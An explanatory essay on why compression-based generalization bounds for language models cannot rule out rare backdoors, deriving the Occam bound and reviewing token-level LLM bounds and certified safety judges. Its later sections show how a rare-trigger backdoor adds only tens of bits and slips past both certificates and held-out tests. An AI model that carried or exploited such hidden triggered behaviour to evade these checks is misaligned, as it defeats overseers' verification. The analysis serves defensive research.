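# Why compression-based generalization bounds cannot rule out backdoors and other rare hidden behaviours

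## What are a compression bound and a backdoor?

A compression bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that sets an upper limit on how often a trained model errs on new inputs. The limit depends on the model's error rate on a set of examples, the number of examples, and the number of bits needed to write the model down. Fewer bits give a tighter limit, so the theorem is also called an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler theories are better. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) derives such a bound for real language models.

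A backdoor is a difference in a model's behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Anyone deploying a model has reason to want proof that it contains no backdoor, and a theorem about fresh inputs might seem to provide it. The theorem's proof, which uses little more than multiplying and adding probabilities, is the easiest place to see exactly what the theorem limits, and therefore how much it can help.

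### Empirical and population risk

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer "approve" or "refuse" to customers' written refund requests, and the shop's policy determines which answer is right. The loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's *empirical risk* is its average loss over n requests with known answers, so 30 mistakes in 1,000 requests give an empirical risk of 3%. Its *population risk* is its expected loss on a new request from the same source, which here is the probability that it gets the next request wrong. We can't observe the population risk directly, so a bound uses quantities we can observe, such as the empirical risk, to put an upper limit on it.

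That inference usually rests on the assumption that the requests are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each request comes from the same fixed probability distribution and doesn't depend on the others. The assumption fails if the mix of requests changes between June and December, or if one customer's letter prompts the next. A population risk is always defined under a particular distribution. Kearns and Vazirani, in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, note that the standard definition of learning measures predictive success on the same distribution that supplied the examples.

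A low empirical risk proves little by itself, because the model may have been chosen to fit those same requests. At the extreme, a model could store all n requests and their correct answers in a table and refuse everything else. It would have zero empirical risk but no predictive power, and Kearns and Vazirani use the same table as their example of such a hypothesis. Unlike a rule that captures a pattern, the table gets longer with every example.

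### Description length

The *description length* of a model h, written |h|, is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write h down in an agreed code, which gives each possible model its own string of bits. For a neural network, the simplest code lists the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, 25,000 parameters at 4 bits each take 100,000 bits. If most parameters are zero, listing only the nonzero ones and their positions takes fewer bits. McAllester (2013) derives the bound for both codes in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*.

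The code has to satisfy two conditions. First, people must fix it before they see the data, since otherwise they could wait for training to finish and then assign the resulting model a one-bit string. Second, the code must be *prefix-free*, which means that no model's string is the beginning of another's. The strings 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix-free code for three models, but 0, 1 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0, and a reader who has just seen a 0 cannot tell whether the string is complete. Adding an end-of-word symbol always fixes this, but it makes the strings somewhat longer.

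Prefix-free codes obey *Kraft's inequality*, which says that the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all models in the code is at most 1. For the strings 0, 10 and 11 the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The strings 0, 1 and 01 would give 1.25, but they are not prefix-free because 01 begins with 0. Shalev-Shwartz's *IML Lecture 5* proves the inequality using a fair coin. We toss the coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the string so far is the name of a model. The chance of stopping at a particular model h is 2^(−|h|), because |h| tosses must each fall the right way and, since no name begins another, we cannot stop at a different model first. Each run stops at one model at most, so these outcomes are mutually exclusive and their chances add up to at most 1.

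Few models can have short descriptions, because at most 2^k models can have a description of k bits or fewer (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*).

### Deriving the bound

If a single model is chosen before anyone looks at the data, and its population risk is above ε, then it gets any one request right with probability below 1 − ε. The requests are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the model gets all n requests right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no larger than e^(−nε), where e ≈ 2.718. For example, a model that errs on 1% of requests has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting all of 1,000 requests right.

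However, training searches an enormous set of candidate models and returns one that fits, and a bad candidate may get every request right by luck. Among 100,000 models that each err 1% of the time, about four on average will get all 1,000 requests right.

The proof handles this with a budget. Choose a total probability of failure, δ, that you can live with, say 0.05. Give each model h an allowance of δ·2^(−|h|), so that models with short names get a large share of the budget and models with long names a tiny one. Then set a threshold ε for each model, just high enough that a model with a risk above it would fit all n samples with a probability no greater than its allowance:

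e^(−nε) = δ·2^(−|h|)

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for ε gives

ε = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

It remains to add up the allowances. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact that mathematicians call the union bound. So the probability that any model at all fits every sample while exceeding its own threshold is at most δ times the sum of all the 2^(−|h|), and Kraft's inequality caps that sum at 1. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, every model that makes no errors on them satisfies

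population risk ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Yang, Li and colleagues give the full proof in this form. The statement covers all models at once, so it applies to the trained model however the training procedure found it. The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the samples, not to any particular model. With δ = 0.05, at most one draw in twenty produces samples on which some model exceeds its limit. The proof also doesn't assume that the world is simple. McAllester stresses that the learner's preference among rules need not be related to the actual distribution of situations. If the preference is bad, the models that fit the data will have long names, and the limit will be loose but still true.

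### A worked example

Suppose the shop has n = 1,000,000 requests with known answers, a model with a description length of 100,000 bits gets them all right, and δ = 0.05. Then |h| ln 2 is about 69,315 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the population risk is at most 69,318 / 1,000,000, or about 6.93%.

Nearly all of this comes from the *complexity term*, the part of the bound that grows with description length and shrinks with the number of samples. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in a billion adds less than 0.002 percentage points to the limit. The 6.93% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the model's true population risk may be close to zero.

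The example shows why the word "compression" fits. A list of one million answers, each either "approve" or "refuse", takes one million bits, but someone who already has the requests can regenerate the list from the model, which takes 100,000. Kearns and Vazirani likewise describe a short consistent hypothesis as a compressed copy of the labels. The bound depends on this compression. At a description length of about 1.44 million bits the limit reaches 100%, and from there on the bound is *vacuous*, meaning no better than what anyone could have said without data. The lookup table is far past that point because it has to store the requests as well as the answers.

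Most models do make some errors on their samples, and for them the first step of the proof no longer works, because it relied on a perfect record. Finzi and colleagues quote the standard replacement, which for a loss between 0 and 1 reads

population risk ≤ empirical risk + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With the numbers above, the square root comes to 18.6 percentage points, so a model with an empirical risk of 2% gets a limit of 20.6%. The square root of a small fraction is much larger than the fraction itself. This form of the bound uses a square root because it allows for the worst case, a true error rate near one half, where luck can shift an error count much further than it can near zero. In McAllester's version, which adjusts for the size of the risk, the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most the square root of 2 × population risk × complexity, where complexity is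 the 0.0693 from the error-free case. This gives the model with 2% errors a limit of 17.6%. All of these bounds tighten as n grows and loosen as |h| grows.

### From Occam's razor to PAC-Bayes

*Occam's razor* (1987), a short paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, made the argument well known. Three years earlier, Leslie Valiant had proposed a definition of learning, later named PAC for "probably approximately correct", that requires a learner to return, with high probability, a rule with a small error rate. Blumer and colleagues showed that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations meets this definition. In 1990, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse, which Keinath-Esmail recounts in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). It covers classes in which a rule with a list of exceptions attached is still a member of the class.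 A method that finds short rules can learn whatever is PAC learnable in such a class.

The derivation above supports something weaker than a mathematical justification of Occam's razor. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a paper in the philosophy of science, remarks that the key publications could easily lead one to think their authors saw the theorems as such a justification, at least for noiseless i.i.d. examples. But a short description gives a tight bound only because few descriptions are short, and any prefix-free code fixed in advance will do. A code that assigned its shortest strings only to models with backdoors would give bounds just as valid as those from a sensible code.

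The other main line of work began with McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998), though Guedj (2019) traces the idea to earlier remarks by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson. PAC-Bayes bounds generalize the Occam bound by replacing the single model with a probability distribution over models, and the description length with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much that distribution differs from a prior distribution fixed before seeing the data. If all the probability sits on one model h, and the prior gives h a weight of 2^(−|h|), the divergence is exactly |h| ln 2, as in the Occam bound. This helps with neural networks because their parameters no longer all have to be rounded to a fixed number of bits. PAC-Bayes is still a form of compression. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the divergence as the length of the message that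 would transmit a model sampled from the new distribution, using a code built from the prior.

### Backdoors and triggers

Suppose the refund model has a twin that answers every request the same way, except that it approves any request containing the phrase "as agreed in Lisbon", whatever the policy requires. The phrase is the *trigger*, and the twin's automatic approval of requests containing it is the backdoor. The *trigger probability*, p, is the chance that a request drawn from the training distribution contains the phrase. If one request in 100,000 contains it, p is 0.00001.

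*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. An attacker replaces an original function with a backdoored one. The two functions must disagree on the trigger, which in this set-up is a single input. The probability that they disagree on a random input from the distribution must not exceed a small fixed threshold, so rarity is part of the definition. Earlier theoretical work mostly considered attackers who corrupt the training data, whereas Christiano and colleagues let the attacker change the model in any way. A compression bound depends only on the length of the finished model and its errors on the samples, so it doesn't matter whether an employee edited the parameters, someone planted poisoned examples, or training produced the quirk without anyone intending it.

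The definition compares two functions, but nothing in the functions themselves shows which one is the original. They disagree on the same rare inputs whichever one is called the original. Christiano and colleagues had to break this symmetry with a rule that the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker chooses the original function and before the attacker chooses the backdoored one. In the refund case, the shop's policy breaks the symmetry because it determines which twin is right about the Lisbon letters.

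A compression bound measures a model against the right answers, but only on average over the training distribution. In their paper on recursive language models, Yang and colleagues observe that two predictors can fit the same training data and receive comparable guarantees while disagreeing on other inputs. Description length might still help, since a special case takes extra bits to write down and a sufficiently short model might seem to have no room for one. The question is whether a model that passes the bound, with its 100,000 bits and its million right answers, can still contain a backdoor.

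## What do these bounds guarantee for real language models?

The refund model chose between two answers, and 100,000 bits were enough to describe it. A real language model has millions or billions of parameters and chooses among tens of thousands of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that make up its text. It gives each token a probability of coming next, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. A loss of L bits is as bad as guessing among 2^L equally likely tokens, so random guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, and any bound at or above that level is vacuous. Some papers use natural logarithms and measure loss in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the loss from random guessing is about 11 nats.

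A bound on this loss limits how badly a model predicts text on average. Its usefulness against backdoors depends on which predictions are averaged and which model the theorem applies to. Both have changed as the bounds improved.

### From documents to tokens

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. Because the tokens in a text depend on one another, the researchers used whole documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as their independent samples. The population risk is then the expected loss per token on a new document from the same source. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model needs an extremely short description for the bound to be non-vacuous. To get one, the researchers started from random parameters, which anyone can regenerate from a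 short seed, and trained only a much shorter list of numbers that determines how the parameters change. Only that list, after rounding, has to go into the description.

For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the method gave an upper bound on loss of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This is the difference between guessing among 4,450 tokens and guessing among 50,000. The bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong was 96.41%. The compressed model's loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, much worse than the 4.35 bits that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. But the ordinary model's bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than random guessing, so only the compressed model, which often wrote ungrammatical text, had a meaningful guarantee. Larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, also had bounds of about 12 bits.

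In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) obtained bounds for models that people do use, by counting every token as a sample. The tokens don't have to be independent. Whatever the text so far, the difference between the model's loss on the next token and its expected loss given that text is zero on average. Over a long text these differences largely cancel, much as the results of independent coin tosses do. The Amber dataset raises the number of samples to 1.2 trillion, so a bound can be informative even if the model's description is many billions of bits long. Lotfi and colleagues therefore only had to *quantize* finished models from Meta's LLaMA 2 family, which means rounding each parameter to one of a few values. At about 2 bits per parameter, they obtained an upper limit on the loss of 4.28 bits per token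 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion. Random guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token with LLaMA's smaller vocabulary. The upper limits on how often the model's top guess is wrong were 47.5% and 58.3%, respectively.

The 70-billion-parameter model gets the weaker guarantee because its description is ten times as long. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root formula for models that make some errors adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on the error rate for a description of 140 billion bits, and about 6 for one of 14 billion bits.

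The LLaMA 2 models fine-tuned for conversation got looser bounds than the base models. Lotfi and colleagues say this is because training for dialogue makes a model worse at predicting the next token of ordinary text. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the bounds as reassurance about an assistant, since a bound can loosen even when the model has become a better assistant.

### Where 1.8 nats come from

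Finzi and colleagues bound the same average over tokens as the second Lotfi paper, with a smaller penalty. Their theorem reads

population risk ≤ empirical risk + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. C, the complexity, is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. For a model with N parameters at b bits each and D training tokens,

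C = (N/D) · b · ln 2

plus a term for the failure probability δ that is negligible when D is in the billions. The ratio N/D is about 1/20 for a *compute-optimal* model, one whose developer has split a fixed computing budget between parameters and data so as to get the lowest loss. With 3 bits per parameter, C comes to 0.104, which Finzi and colleagues round up to 1/9. They then work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

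| Term | What it pays for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Description length, times the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Variation of the loss between tokens, with Σ about 1/10 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Smoothing, which caps the loss | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | Rise in training loss from rounding the parameters | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, so the theorem bounds its population risk at 3.8. This guarantee is loose but substantial, since a bound would be vacuous at about 11. In terms of equally likely tokens, the model does about as well on its training data as someone guessing among 7, and the theorem ensures that on resampled tokens it does no worse than someone guessing among 45, compared with 50,000 for blind guessing.

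The loss variation Σ measures how far the loss on individual tokens strays from the loss expected under the model's own probabilities. When losses vary little, chance can't shift their average far, so in Finzi and colleagues' inequality the worst-case square root from the simpler bound appears only in the small Σ term. Under the simpler bound, the complexity alone would have added at least 11 × √(C/2), or 2.6 nats, instead of 1.2.

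The bound includes a smoothing term because log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives zero probability to the token that comes next, the loss is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Mixing a small share of random guessing into the model's predictions prevents this. Finzi and colleagues think the resulting √(2C) is pessimistic and that a different approach could probably improve it.

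They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, at 4 bits per parameter. At that precision, C ln V and the smoothing term already add up to about 2.0 nats, and neither falls as the models grow, because N/D stays the same. The loss variation, the quantization gap and the training loss all fall with size, so larger models got better bounds. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because it did not quantize properly.

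### Shorter descriptions

Since C dominates the total, a tighter bound needs a shorter description of the network, and multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per parameter is a crude way to describe it. Another way is to measure the information that training puts into the network. In this method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first batch of data in a code based on the network's predictions, so that likely data take few bits. Both then train on that batch, which gives them the same slightly better network, and they use it to code the next batch. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the bits needed to code the same data with the trained network, estimates how much information the network holds.

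For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues found that this estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a network's information per training token falls as the network gets bigger. At Pythia's sizes, the estimate is still larger than the one based on parameter count alone. It should become the smaller of the two somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

In their paper on compression and generalization, Yang and colleagues call the remainder the *prequential regret*. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures, and compared each network's regret with the gap between its training and test performance. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.92. A rival estimate of the information in the parameters had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. The regret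 can be computed from the training run alone, without held-out data, which makes it an attractive way to judge how much a network has overfitted on average.

The accompanying theorem is much weaker than the correlation. It concerns a finite, fixed test set instead of a population. Because its code has to specify which examples were in the training set, it excludes only results with a probability below one divided by the number of possible splits into training and test sets. If a network makes no training errors but gets every test example wrong, the probability that a random split would put all the errors in the test set equals that threshold, so the theorem can't exclude a test error of 100%. Yang and colleagues leave population risk and language models to future work.

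The tightest bound for language models so far comes from *Requential Coding* (2026), which applies Finzi and colleagues' theorem with a shorter code built using self-generated training data. For a model with 247 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the certified gap on OpenWebText is 0.26 nats per token, about a seventh of the 1.8 in the worked example. Better codes will probably reduce it further by shrinking the right-hand side of the inequality, but a backdoor can still escape because the left-hand side measures only average loss.

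### The contexts come from the training data

Finzi and colleagues define the population risk as

(1/D) · Σₖ E[ loss(Xₖ | X₍<k₎) | X₍<k₎ ]

Here Xₖ is the token at position k of the training text, and X₍<k₎ is its *context*, everything before it. E is an expected value, and the last vertical bar means that the context stays as it was in the training text while only the next token is drawn afresh.

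Suppose a customer's letter in the training text contains the words "The lamp arrived broken". After "arrived", the theorem holds the text so far fixed and averages the model's loss over every possible next token, such as "broken", "late" or "without", weighting each token by its true probability. At the next position, the context is again the customer's actual text, including "broken".

Suppose that the phrase "as agreed in Lisbon" appears nowhere in the training text, and that we change a model's predictions however we like, but only after that phrase. No context in the sum contains the phrase, so none of the D terms changes. The original and altered models therefore have exactly the same population risk under this definition, and the same empirical risk. If some letter contains "as agreed in", the resampling can draw "Lisbon" as the next token, so the sum includes the loss on predicting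 "Lisbon". But it never includes the loss on predictions made after the complete trigger phrase.

The older document-level bound has poor numbers, but it does cover new contexts, because it applies to whole new documents and these can contain phrases that no training document did. It therefore includes the model's predictions after "as agreed in Lisbon", though only in proportion to how often such a document turns up. Moving from documents to tokens gave researchers a bound for useful models, but that bound doesn't cover new contexts at all.

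Lotfi and colleagues write in the token-level paper that the bound ensures generalization when the next tokens in training contexts are resampled, "but not on data with contexts that are different." They also argue that the average it bounds is more informative than it looks. Many different tokens can follow most contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on resampled tokens by memorizing the ones it saw. Across GPT-2 models of several sizes, their estimates of this average had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity, a standard measure of prediction loss, on other language tasks. This is good evidence that the average tracks general ability across a family of models. It isn't evidence about whether a model has a trigger, because two models that differ only after one phrase would have the same average and practically the same scores on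 the tasks.

Finzi and colleagues list the fixed contexts among the limits of their work. They write that good next-token prediction in training contexts should intuitively carry over to full sequences, but that the gap between the two still needs explaining. They add that a bound on prediction loss for natural text may matter less than a bound on the quality of what a model generates. This second limit also matters for backdoors, because their harm lies in what the model itself writes or does, while the loss scores the probabilities the model assigns to text that people have written.

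### The certified copy and the deployed model

Finzi and colleagues' theorem applies to a copy of the trained model with rounded parameters and smoothed predictions, not to the model itself. Smoothing mixes in random guessing, and the best share to mix in is about C/(1 + C), or one tenth in the worked example. The certified copy therefore spreads a tenth of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, so nobody would deploy it. Smoothing also caps the copy's loss on any single token at about 13 nats. The theorem depends on this cap, but the cap also means that no single prediction, however serious its consequences, can add more than about 13 nats to a total that is averaged over billions of predictions.

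Rounding might matter more for hidden behaviour than smoothing does. In the token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short rules and some random, then rounded the parameters more and more coarsely. The models lost the random sequences far sooner than the regular ones. A trigger phrase tied to an arbitrary response resembles a memorized fact more than a pattern, so rounding could conceivably remove a backdoor that the original model still has. The experiment involved no backdoors, but this possibility is a reason not to treat the absence of a backdoor in the rounded copy as proof that the original has none.

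*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) extends the guarantee to the original model through a simpler surrogate, which uses only a limited number of "concepts" from a fixed pool. Its theorem bounds the original model's risk by the sum of the surrogate's empirical risk, a measured difference in loss between the two models, and several penalties. This is a real advance on a bound for a copy, because it covers the model that people actually run. But the measured difference is an average over samples. If the original has a backdoor and the surrogate doesn't, the backdoor increases the difference only in proportion to how often the trigger appears in those samples, and not at all if it never appears.

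### Certifying a safety judge

So far the loss has measured how well a model predicts text, which is a poor proxy for safety. The proofs work for any loss with a known range, so a natural response is to choose a loss that measures safety directly and bound that instead.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify *safety judges* in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. A safety judge is a language model that reads a user's prompt, usually together with another model's response, and labels it safe or unsafe. The main loss counts wrong labels, as in the refund example, so the population risk is the probability that the judge mislabels a new prompt–response pair. The prompt comes from a fixed source and the response from a fixed model, called the *generator*.

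To keep the description short, they start from an existing judge and train only an *adaptor*, a small set of numbers that adjusts the existing parameters. Their most compact design uses very few numbers per layer. In Llama Guard 3, a judge from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits, and a shared scale factor takes another 16. The adaptor is thus 80 bits long, about as much as ten letters of plain text, apart from a few bits for a random seed and bookkeeping. By the square-root formula, 80 bits and 792 examples would add about 19 percentage points to the empirical risk. Standard adaptors take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark, and the bound for these adaptors was 100% in every test.

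Lamb and colleagues adapted five judges, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, to each of four benchmarks. The ranges below cover the five judges with the compact adaptor, and the certified limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Examples | Certified limit on errors | Errors on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
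| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

All of these limits are informative, because they are below the 50% error rate of a judge that tossed a coin. On BeaverTails they are also tight, within 2 percentage points of each judge's measured error, but on Egida the gap is around 20 points. Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label, which matters if an operator blocks responses when that probability passes a threshold. These limits are weaker on the small benchmarks. On Egida they run from 0.307 to 0.337, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering "50%".

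The certified model here can be the deployed one if the operator runs the judge with the rounded adaptor, but this loses some accuracy. On BeaverTails, the compact adaptors' error rates were between 2.1 and 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the standard ones.

The certificate depends on three conditions:

- The examples must be an i.i.d. sample from the distribution that the judge will face. That distribution may contain attacks, and Egida in fact consists of attempts to trick models into unsafe answers.
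- The generator must stay fixed, including its parameters, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its sampling settings and the source of its prompts. After any such change, someone has to recompute the certificate on labelled examples from the new distribution.
- The existing judge must be fixed before anyone draws the sample. Its billions of parameters then add nothing to the description length, and neither would a backdoor among them.

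If these conditions hold, the certificate rules out frequent errors. With a limit of 16.9%, the best judge on BeaverTails can't be wrong about one pair in five. The certificate also rules out some backdoors. The judge's risk is at least the probability of the trigger times the error rate on pairs that contain it, so a trigger that always makes the judge wrong can't appear in more than 16.9% of pairs. But a phrase that appears in one pair in 100,000 could make the judge wrong every time and account for only 0.001 percentage points of the risk.

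The 0-1 loss counts a false alarm and a missed dangerous response equally. If a judge has a certified error rate of 16.9%, its errors could all be false alarms or all be misses. An operator who cares mainly about misses would need a separate loss for them.

An ordinary held-out test gives much the same assurance. If the operator keeps some labelled pairs out of training, the judge's error rate on those pairs limits its population risk without any reference to description length. Holding out 30,000 pairs, a tenth of BeaverTails, would add a margin of only about 0.7 percentage points. Lamb and colleagues found that their certificates were tighter than the held-out test when only a small share of the data was held out, by as much as 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out test matched them when about 10% of the data was held out on the two small benchmarks and 1% on Aegis, and on BeaverTails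 the methods stayed within 3 points of each other. Compression lets the operator train on all the labelled examples, which is useful when there are only 792 of them. But both methods limit only the average error, so a judge that fails only on a rare phrase can pass both.

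## How far do a backdoor's extra bits move the bound?

Description length is the only part of the bound that a rare backdoor might still affect. Describing a backdoor takes some number of extra bits, k, and the bound grows with each one. A tight bound would be evidence against a backdoor only if k had to be large, because with a small k the backdoored model gets nearly the same bound as the clean model. We can easily find an upper limit on k by describing the backdoored model as the clean model plus an exception.

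### The clean model plus an exception

Let f be the clean model, t a test that checks an input for the trigger, and g the behaviour that the trigger sets off. The backdoored model h is then

h(x) = g(x) if x passes the test t, and f(x) otherwise

To describe h, write a fixed instruction for combining three parts, then the string for f, the string for t and a string for g. Because the code is prefix-free, a reader can see where each string stops and the next begins. By the time the reader gets to g, they already have f, so the string for g can reuse parts of f instead of repeating them. Therefore the shortest description of h satisfies

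|h| ≤ |f| + |t| + |g given f| + c

where c is the length of the combining instruction, which is the same for every f, t and g. The clean model's own length cancels when we subtract, so k is at most |t| + |g given f| + c.

The term "g given f" is a conditional description length. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains it as the length of the shortest program that prints one object given another as free input, and extends the idea from strings to functions. *Information Distance* (2010) gives the matching addition rule, under which the information in a pair equals the information in the first member plus the information needed to recover the second from the first, up to a small correction. Our inequality uses only the easy half of this rule, that two descriptions placed end to end describe the pair.

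A code that only lists a network's parameters has no if-then instruction, but anyone can add one by starting every string with an extra bit, which is 0 if a parameter list follows and 1 if an if-then description follows. The new code is still prefix-free, people can still fix it before seeing the data, and each clean model's description becomes one bit longer. Lamb and colleagues use a similar extra bit in their certificates for safety judges. They store each adaptor either raw or compressed, whichever is shorter, and the bit records the choice.

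### The response

In the refund example, g is the answer "approve". The clean model can already give that answer, and there are only two answers, so one bit is enough.

A language model's backdoor may do something more elaborate, such as writing insecure code. The number of bits g needs then depends mostly on what the clean model f can already do. If f can write insecure code on request, g can be f with an instruction placed before the input. The instruction "write code with a hidden flaw" has 29 characters, or 232 bits at 8 bits per character. If f can't program at all, g has to contain the whole ability and could take many millions of bits.

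Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, draw this distinction between eliciting a skill a model already has and teaching it a new one. In one of their toy models, a learner must find out which of m possible rules applies. The uncertainty is log₂ m bits, and a single well-chosen example can remove all of it. For instance, a reply to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4" or "A simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of reply is wanted without teaching any arithmetic. By the same calculation, picking one of a thousand behaviours a model already has takes about 10 bits, however complicated the behaviour is.

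Some real updates are nearly this small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7.6 billion parameters, and fixed random matrices spread the effect of the 13 numbers across the network. At 16 bits each, the numbers take 208 bits. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. In a separate comparison on six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%.

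Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, such as by making its answers longer. Their baselines fit this explanation. In the six-benchmark comparison, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training instead of 76%, so how the model was prompted probably accounts for part of the larger gain.

These results don't show that every behaviour can be trained into a model with so few numbers. All the tests were in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, reached only 83% with 13 numbers, and models from the LLaMA family needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models. But larger models needed fewer numbers to get most of the benefit, as we would expect if they have more skills to draw on.

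The 13 numbers changed the model's behaviour on every input, whereas Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a behaviour that depends on a trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, they trained a single vector, a fixed list of numbers, to make Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe options otherwise. They added the same vector to the model's internal activity just before every answer, with or without the trigger. The model's choices still depended on the trigger, with close to 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind.

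Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the trigger words may already carry some information associated with risk, and that the vector makes the model check for it. If that's right, the clean model already does much of the computation needed to test for the trigger, and the description of the backdoor can reuse that computation. The vector is far from minimal, since its few thousand numbers take tens of thousands of bits at 16 bits each. That is still less than a millionth of the length of the model's full parameter list.

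### The trigger

Suppose a fixed rule sorts all possible inputs into 1,024 groups of equal probability. Each group then has a probability of 1/1,024, and a 10-bit number is enough to name it. In general, no more than 1/p separate groups of probability p can fit into a total probability of 1, so naming one of them takes about

log₂(1/p) bits

Naming a trigger takes one more bit each time its probability halves. A trigger with a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and one with a probability of one in a trillion takes about 40. The second is ten million times rarer but takes only 23 more bits.

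For a phrase, we must also allow for the many places it might begin. Suppose "as agreed in Lisbon" appears in one request in 100,000, and each request has about 200 possible starting places. The chance that the phrase starts at any one place is then about one in 20 million. A code based on a good language model, fixed in advance, would describe the phrase in about 24 bits. Without such a code, someone could write out its 19 characters in 152 bits.

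The logarithm gives the typical number of bits needed to describe a trigger, but some rare triggers need far fewer. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* points out that individual items can have far shorter descriptions than their probabilities suggest. For example, a request that repeats the word "refund" ten thousand times is extremely unlikely, but a few words describe it completely. There are only a few short strings, so only a few triggers can have descriptions this short, but a backdoor needs only one trigger.

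Other triggers take more bits to describe than the logarithm. If a backdoor had to respond to a hundred unrelated letters, the description would have to identify each of them. If the trigger were "the customer is lying", the description would have to include a way to detect lies, unless the clean model already had one. The small numbers above apply to triggers that are easy to recognize, which anyone who wants to set off a backdoor would naturally choose.

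### Putting the bits into the bound

For the backdoor in the refund model, 24 bits describe the phrase and one bit describes the answer. Allowing 75 bits for the combining instruction gives k = 100.

In the running example, with a million requests and no errors, each extra bit raises the limit on population risk by ln 2 / 1,000,000, or about 0.00007 percentage points. The backdoor therefore raises the limit from about 6.932% to 6.939%. Raising it by a full percentage point would take about 14,400 bits, enough for a page of plain text. The trigger's rarity hardly matters:

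| The trigger appears in one request in | Bits to name it | Increase in the limit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0007 |
| 100,000 | 17 | 0.0012 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 0.0021 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 0.0028 |

Under a simplicity prior, which halves a model's probability with every extra bit, a backdoor that adds 100 bits would make a model 2^100 times less likely than the same model without it. This factor has little effect on the bound, which uses only its logarithm, divided by the number of samples.

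The result is similar for models that make some errors. With an empirical risk of 2%, the square-root version of the bound rises from 20.617% to 20.626%.

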